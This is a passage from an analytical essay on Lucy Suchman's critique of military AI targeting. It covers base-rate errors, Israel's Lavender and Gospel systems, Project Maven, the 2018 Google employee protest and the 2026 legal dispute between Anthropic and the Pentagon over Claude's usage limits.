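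The 2 percent figure shows that a campaign Americans associated with hunting terrorist leaders mostly killed other people. Many of the strikes were "signature strikes," in which the CIA attacked groups of men because of their behavior, without knowing who they were. The figure does not measure the accuracy of AI, since most of the strikes took place years before Maven existed.

### A test that is 99 percent accurate

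Even if everyone agreed on who was a combatant, it would be hard to find a few of them in a large population. In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 100 of them combatants, a test that is 99 percent accurate for both combatants and everyone else would flag 99 combatants and 9,999 other people. Someone flagged by the test would have about a 1 percent chance of being a combatant.

The result depends heavily on how rare combatants are. If the same city had 20,000 of them, the test would flag 19,800 combatants and 9,800 others, so about two-thirds of the list would be correct. That is much better, but still a terrible basis for killing people without further evidence. A commander told only that the system is "99 percent accurate" cannot tell these situations apart.

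### Who controls the war?

Suchman's chapter begins with a 2016 briefing she gave to United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. She argued that such weapons could not obey the law of war and that governments should prohibit them. Campaigners for a ban usually ask for "meaningful human control." One of them, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, ranks five levels of control, from a person who finds and selects the target to a program that does everything. Suchman accepts only Sharkey's highest level and possibly the next, in which a program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them. She doesn't think it is enough for a person to approve a target the program has selected.

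She now thinks the demand for meaningful human control, though necessary, is too narrow, because people can control every weapon well in an illegal war. Her example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That year Katharine Gun, a translator at a British intelligence agency, leaked an American request for help spying on United Nations delegates, whose votes the United States wanted. Prosecutors charged Gun, then dropped the case after her lawyer threatened to challenge the war's legality in court. Suchman asks whether meaningful human control should include refusing to use a weapon when the war is unlawful.

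It may be unfair to expect AI principles to settle whether a war is justified. The law deliberately separates whether a war is legal from the rules for fighting it, so that soldiers on both sides owe civilians the same protection. Engineers who test a targeting system cannot decide whether their country should invade another. But it is reasonable to object when officials call a system "responsible" and people take that as approval of the whole operation. Suchman is less clear about the remedy. She calls for democratic control over the decision to go to war, but in her own example a leak and enormous protests failed to stop the invasion.

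### Does any of this depend on AI being weak?

Little of her argument depends on her 2021 description of AI as data analytics, which no longer fits the models of 2026. Even an extremely capable system can still hit the wrong person, learn from disputed labels or serve in an illegal war.

Her 2016 briefing is more open to challenge. Suchman reasoned that a machine can follow a rule only if its designers specify exactly when the rule applies, and that the law of war depends too much on judgment for that. This was true of the photocopier, but today's general-purpose models can take a rule written in ordinary language and apply it to a case that no programmer anticipated. Her argument no longer shows that machines cannot do this reliably enough in a war, which now has to be tested. But even excellent judgment cannot make up for missing facts. If the only evidence against a man is that he changed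 his phone, a better model still cannot determine why he changed it.

### Can the principles work?

The board added 12 recommendations because it did not expect the five adjectives to be enough on their own. These included a senior committee to oversee AI projects, benchmarks that compare AI systems with people, better testing, and closer scrutiny of the riskiest uses. As an example of what a culture of safety can achieve, the board cited the Navy's nuclear reactors, which had operated for more than 6,900 reactor-years without an accident that harmed people or marine life.

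This is a serious reply to the charge of ethics-washing, since good procedures do make dangerous machines safer. But the comparison is less helpful for targeting. Everyone agrees on what a reactor accident is, and the Navy can measure a release of radiation, but a military that kills the wrong man may record him as a combatant and never discover the mistake.

Some evidence also supports Allen's argument about sparing civilians. New America estimates that civilians and people of unknown status made up about 47 percent of those killed by drones in Pakistan under George W. Bush and 16 percent under Barack Obama. Bergen attributes the drop to several factors, including smaller munitions, drones that could watch for longer, and an order requiring Obama's personal approval for any strike without a "near certainty" of no civilian deaths. If he is right, rules and technology together saved lives,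 although the estimates depend on the same uncertain labels.

Suchman replies that improvements like these leave the choice of target as doubtful as before. She also rejects the idea that human mistakes are a reason to automate, because in her view nobody can specify these situations for a machine. However, she says little about the comparison with older kinds of bombing, which matters because if a government is going to attack anyway, it is better that it kills fewer bystanders. But a military may use the time it saves to attack many more targets.

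### Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is the best-known case, though much of the information comes from anonymous insiders. Informed Comment (2024) summarizes interviews that two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, conducted with 13 officials who worked with three systems, called Lavender, Gospel and "Where's Daddy?" Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants, and Gospel picks out buildings and other fixed targets. The systems reportedly look for features such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving often, which many civilians also do in a war.

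The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that reviews of some targets take 20 seconds and that the military routinely runs its systems with confidence levels as low as 80 percent. If that percentage were well calibrated, one in five people identified at that level would be the wrong person. Outsiders don't know whether it is, and a reviewer can't do much to find out in 20 seconds.

According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, people still decided how many civilians each strike could kill, and in some cases accepted hundreds of deaths for one senior target. Even if Lavender had identified every militant correctly, those civilians would still have died. This supports Suchman's view that a responsible-AI checklist can miss the most important decision.

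The military also used data tools for purposes other than choosing targets. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a map that divided Gaza into 620 sections and colored each one by how many residents had evacuated, as estimated from the location of their phones. A section could look emptier than it was if people's phones had run out of power.

Suchman told NPR in 2023 that Israel's campaign in Gaza appeared to be "aimed at maximum devastation" and asked how that fit with Israel's claims about its AI. In "Il/legal War" she calls the military's use of algorithmic targeting criminal. She notes in a 2024 article that Israel says it is acting in self-defense after the Hamas massacre of October 7, 2023.

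### Iraq, Iran and what remains secret

The United States has used AI in a similar supporting role. In February 2024 it attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. According to Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, Central Command's chief technology officer said Maven had helped identify them. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) names Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, as the first known civilian to die in strikes that the US acknowledged were AI-assisted. Central Command later said it "did not know," an answer that is hard to reconcile with the principle that AI should be traceable.

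In the 2026 war with Iran, when American forces hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Maven picked out possible targets from satellite images and other intelligence. Claude helped planners sort and prioritize them, and people made the final decisions, according to Georgia Tech. That averages one target every 86 seconds, though planners could have spent longer on each one because they can work at the same time and prepare targets in advance. Some targets, such as airfields, were also much easier to identify than a combatant out of uniform.

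The public doesn't know how many of the 1,000 targets were proposed by software, how many of its suggestions people rejected, or how often it was wrong. Without these figures, Suchman cites predictive policing, where an investigation by The Markup found that fewer than 1 percent of predictions matched reported crimes. Because predictive policing is a different technology, this finding is a poor substitute for the missing military data.

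### American policy in 2026

The Defense Innovation Board and the Joint AI Center were supposed to look after the Pentagon's AI principles, and the center was supposed to check that the department followed them. Neither still exists as a separate body. A separate Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets conditions for such weapons but does not ban them.

The main dispute in 2026 has been over who sets the limits on military AI. Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, writes that the Pentagon wants AI at the center of its strategy and has clashed publicly with Anthropic over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's principles call for AI systems that experts can audit, but they do not require the Pentagon to show anyone else the results.

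## What does she ask technology workers to refuse, and has refusal worked?

The Pentagon asked for its AI principles a month after a revolt at Google, and Suchman thinks the revolt was the reason. Google had joined Project Maven in September 2017 to help analyze drone video, and it kept quiet about the work. The contract ran through another company, ECS Federal, and a non-disclosure agreement with the Pentagon required Google's approval for public statements. These details come from *Google says it will not renew Project Maven* (Morrow, 2018), a World Socialist Web Site article that draws on internal emails published by larger outlets. In one email, Fei-Fei Li, then chief AI scientist at Google's cloud division, worried that the press would pick up the idea that Google was "secretly building AI weapons."

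Employees found out anyway. Suchman told Hendrix that they had never signed up for such work and had no confidence that anyone could use their technology this way legally and ethically. More than 3,100 employees, and later about 4,000, signed a letter saying that Google should not be in the business of war. Hundreds joined an internal discussion called "Maven conscientious objectors," and about a dozen resigned. One of those who resigned had petitioned to name a conference room for Clara Immerwahr, a chemist in Germany who opposed the military use of science and took her own life in 1915.

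In May 2018 Suchman wrote an open letter to Google's leaders with Lilly Irani, of the University of California, San Diego, and Peter Asaro, of the New School in New York. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, published the letter. The three made the same case in a Guardian article, *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped*. By then, more than 700 researchers supported them.

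Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud division, told employees on June 1 that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Suchman told Morrow that the resistance had posed "a tangible obstacle to growing relations with the DoD." She also suspected that Google would look for ways of "sustaining their Pentagon relations and spinning them as benign."

Academics kept signing the open letter, which had 1,179 signatures by June 25. The first 100 names, listed in ICRAC's *Researchers in Support of Google Employees*, include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the linguist Noam Chomsky, and an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. They also include Severo Ornstein and Austin Henderson, Suchman's colleagues at PARC in the 1980s.

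### What the open letter demanded

Suchman, Irani and Asaro asked Google and its parent company, Alphabet, to:

- end the Maven contract;
- commit not to develop military technologies, and not to let anyone use the personal data it had collected for military operations;
- pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use autonomous weapons, and support efforts to ban them.

Their first reason was that Maven would involve Google in targeted killing, including strikes on people whose names the attackers did not know. They thought more accurate image analysis would not fix this. Suchman's greatest concern, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google’s Involvement With Military*, was that the military would rely even more on "profiling and guilt by association" to make sense of so much data. The three also predicted that commanders who came to trust the software would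 be tempted to cut back human review. They argued that serving one country's military conflicted with Google's duty to its users around the world.

The prediction was partly right. Maven grew from labeling objects in video to proposing targets, including in the Iran war, although people still made the final decisions there. The worry about users' data was more speculative. The authors wrote of a "possible integration" of Google's data with military surveillance but gave no evidence that Google had handed over anyone's email or photographs.

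The second demand is much broader than the first, covering harmless military technology as well as drones. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced technology, gave a reason for this breadth. A company that helps the military with a benign problem, such as distributing food, can't currently ensure that nobody will later adapt the program for killing. Even if Google had withdrawn completely, the Pentagon would have lost the help of its engineers but could still have used the AI software that Google gives away.

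### The power of the people who build it

Suchman told Hendrix that technology companies' employees have "a lot of power." She did not say much about where it comes from, but Google's secrecy and the money at stake offer clues. She took the secrecy as a sign that the people who made the deal knew how contested it would be. Greene had described a small contract worth $9 million, but in an internal email a colleague expected spending to grow to $250 million a year. Google's managers gave up a chance at that money when their own staff objected. Employees have leverage that outside critics lack because they can withhold their work.

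She credits the protest with prompting ethics guidelines at Google and the Pentagon. Google published its principles in June 2018, promising not to build AI for weapons. The timing fits her account, though the Pentagon might have wanted principles anyway.

This is awkward for Suchman, who thought the Pentagon's principles might be ethics-washing. If Shanahan was right that the principles helped win back the technology industry, the workers' refusal led to a document that made the next refusal less likely. Suchman could fairly reply that even a poor concession shows workers have power. But workers who want to stop a project should be wary of accepting principles instead.

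### Researchers with military grants

Suchman and her co-authors ask less of academics. In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman conclude that researchers with Pentagon money "must engage with the ways in which they are implicated" in American military dominance, but they don't tell anyone to give the money back. Gururaja, who had Pentagon funding himself, joined the project partly to understand what that meant. In the acknowledgments he "appreciates" the funding. The three also thank Carnegie Mellon University, where he was studying, for its "enthusiastic institutional support for the military," which they say largely inspired the paper.

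They mainly ask researchers to stop treating the label "basic research" as an excuse. They think the label gives people "moral wiggle room" to regard their work as unconnected to war. Carnegie Mellon gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Pentagon. In a debate there about the ethics of this money, computer scientists distinguished weapons research from all other research. They classed Crusher, an autonomous tactical vehicle, as non-weapons research because the university had not mounted any weapons on it.

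A researcher could engage with all this and still build Crusher, so this is a weak form of refusal. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan whom they cite, goes further and takes no military funding. But a doctoral student often has little say in who funds the lab. Academics also have less to withhold than Google's engineers did. Basic and applied research together made up less than 10 percent of the Pentagon's research and development spending in 2022.

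### Google goes back

Maven continued without Google, and Palantir became the main contractor for the expanded system. In February 2025 Google dropped the promise about weapons from its principles. That December the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the department, and Google's Gemini was the first model it contracted for, according to *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute*, an encyclopedia article. In 2026 Google agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

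The promise Google's workers won from managers lasted less than seven years. The managers could withdraw it at any time because no law or contract prevented them.

Technology workers protested again in February and March 2026, but they asked for less than in 2018, when Google's employees wanted their company out of the business of war altogether. This time, employees of Google and OpenAI signed letters supporting two limits on military use that a competitor, Anthropic, was trying to keep.

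### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic had gone into military work willingly, calling its July 2025 deal with the Pentagon "a new chapter" in its support for national security, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026). It loosened its usual terms for this kind of customer but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans." These phrases, and most of the dates that follow, come from a later court opinion, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

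In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until February 27 to agree. Officials threatened to label the company a "supply chain risk," a term the government normally uses for technology from hostile countries. According to Wildeford's *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, they also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military, on the ground that its product was essential to national defense. The two threats seem to conflict, since one treats Claude as a security risk and the other treats it as essential. Anthropic refused on February 26.

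Hegseth announced the label the next day, hours before the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. Duffy recounts in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI soon had its own Pentagon agreement and claimed to have secured every safety term Anthropic had wanted. On March 6 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

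Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the company challenged him in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company because it had criticized them, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

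On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, 2–1. Anthropic had told the judges it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch.'" The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using an old one forever. Under the law, they wrote, the risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had been worried about sabotage and deception, and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

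On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former officials of both parties supported the request, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*, 2026). As of November 20 the court had not agreed to a rehearing, but Morse thought it probably would (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

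Anthropic's position falls well short of what Suchman, Irani and Asaro demanded of Google. They wanted Google out of Maven, while Anthropic supplied Claude to Maven's users and objected to only two uses. They also wanted a treaty against autonomous weapons, whereas Anthropic says that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). More reliable AI could remove that objection.

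In *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality*, Nossel writes that there are in effect two Claudes, one bound by the company's published ethical principles and another "available to do just about anything the Pentagon says." That is a little unfair, since Anthropic lost the Pentagon's business over the exceptions. Suchman does not appear to have commented publicly on the dispute or on the workers' letters of 2026, so we can't infer her view of Anthropic from her demands of Google.

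### Somebody else will do it

The obvious objection to refusal is that another company will take the contract, and both cases support it. Palantir built up Maven after Google left. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October 2026 that Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations. Palantir supplies the Maven system, so he was unlikely to say the change had hurt it. But BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and moved to other models.

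In June, the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days ran out on September 2. More than a week later, officials were still planning to move the last classified work off Anthropic by October, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). So one supplier's refusal led to about seven months of work for the Pentagon, even with several rivals eager to help.

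When Suchman called the Google protest a "tangible obstacle," she was claiming roughly that it delayed the work. A delay is useful if legislators or the public use the time to act, and after 2018 they did little to stop Maven. Google's employees also had a reason to refuse that didn't depend on results. They had not signed up to work on drone surveillance, and a person can refuse for that reason while fully expecting someone else to do the job.

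The open letter's best answer is its call for a treaty, because a ban would also bind Google's competitors. Workers can push for a treaty, but only governments can agree to one.

### Who gets to decide?

Another objection is that voters choose a government to run the armed forces, and nobody elected Google's engineers or Anthropic's executives. The appeals court's majority took the practical side of this objection seriously, describing "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail.

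Suchman, Irani and Asaro anticipated the charge that refusal is undemocratic, pointing out that Google had itself gone into military work without any "public debate or deliberation," at home or abroad. If executives can decide privately to supply a war, it is odd to call their staff undemocratic for asking them to stop. They also pointed out that Google's users live in many countries, and most cannot vote in American elections. These are good replies, but they don't show that engineers should decide instead. Rosen (2026), in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, treats that dispute as a sign that the rules are inadequate, and Congress could write better ones.

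The two objections also weaken each other. If the Pentagon replaced Claude with no effect on operations, Anthropic did not overrule anyone, because the government could buy from someone else. A company has more power over the military when it sells a product that soldiers come to depend on and keeps control of how they may use it. That was the majority's concern about Claude, and it would not apply to a company that had never worked with the military. On this point, Suchman's more radical demand is easier to defend than Anthropic's moderate one. It gets harder to defend if every capable company refuses together, because then an elected government could not get what it wanted.

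### The careful people leave

Refusal may also remove the people most likely to object next time. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on robotics, resigned after its agreement with the Pentagon. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got." Insiders can also alert the public, which learned about Maven only because Google employees objected to it.

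But Suchman and her co-authors asked Google to withdraw and did not ask anyone to resign. Most of the employees who had signed the petition stayed. Suchman had also stayed at PARC in the 1980s while she campaigned with Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

A company that stays involved may not gain much influence. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic reportedly raised concerns with Palantir about how its technology had been used. Anthropic has suggested there was a misunderstanding. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, cited an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation abroad as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working. Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.
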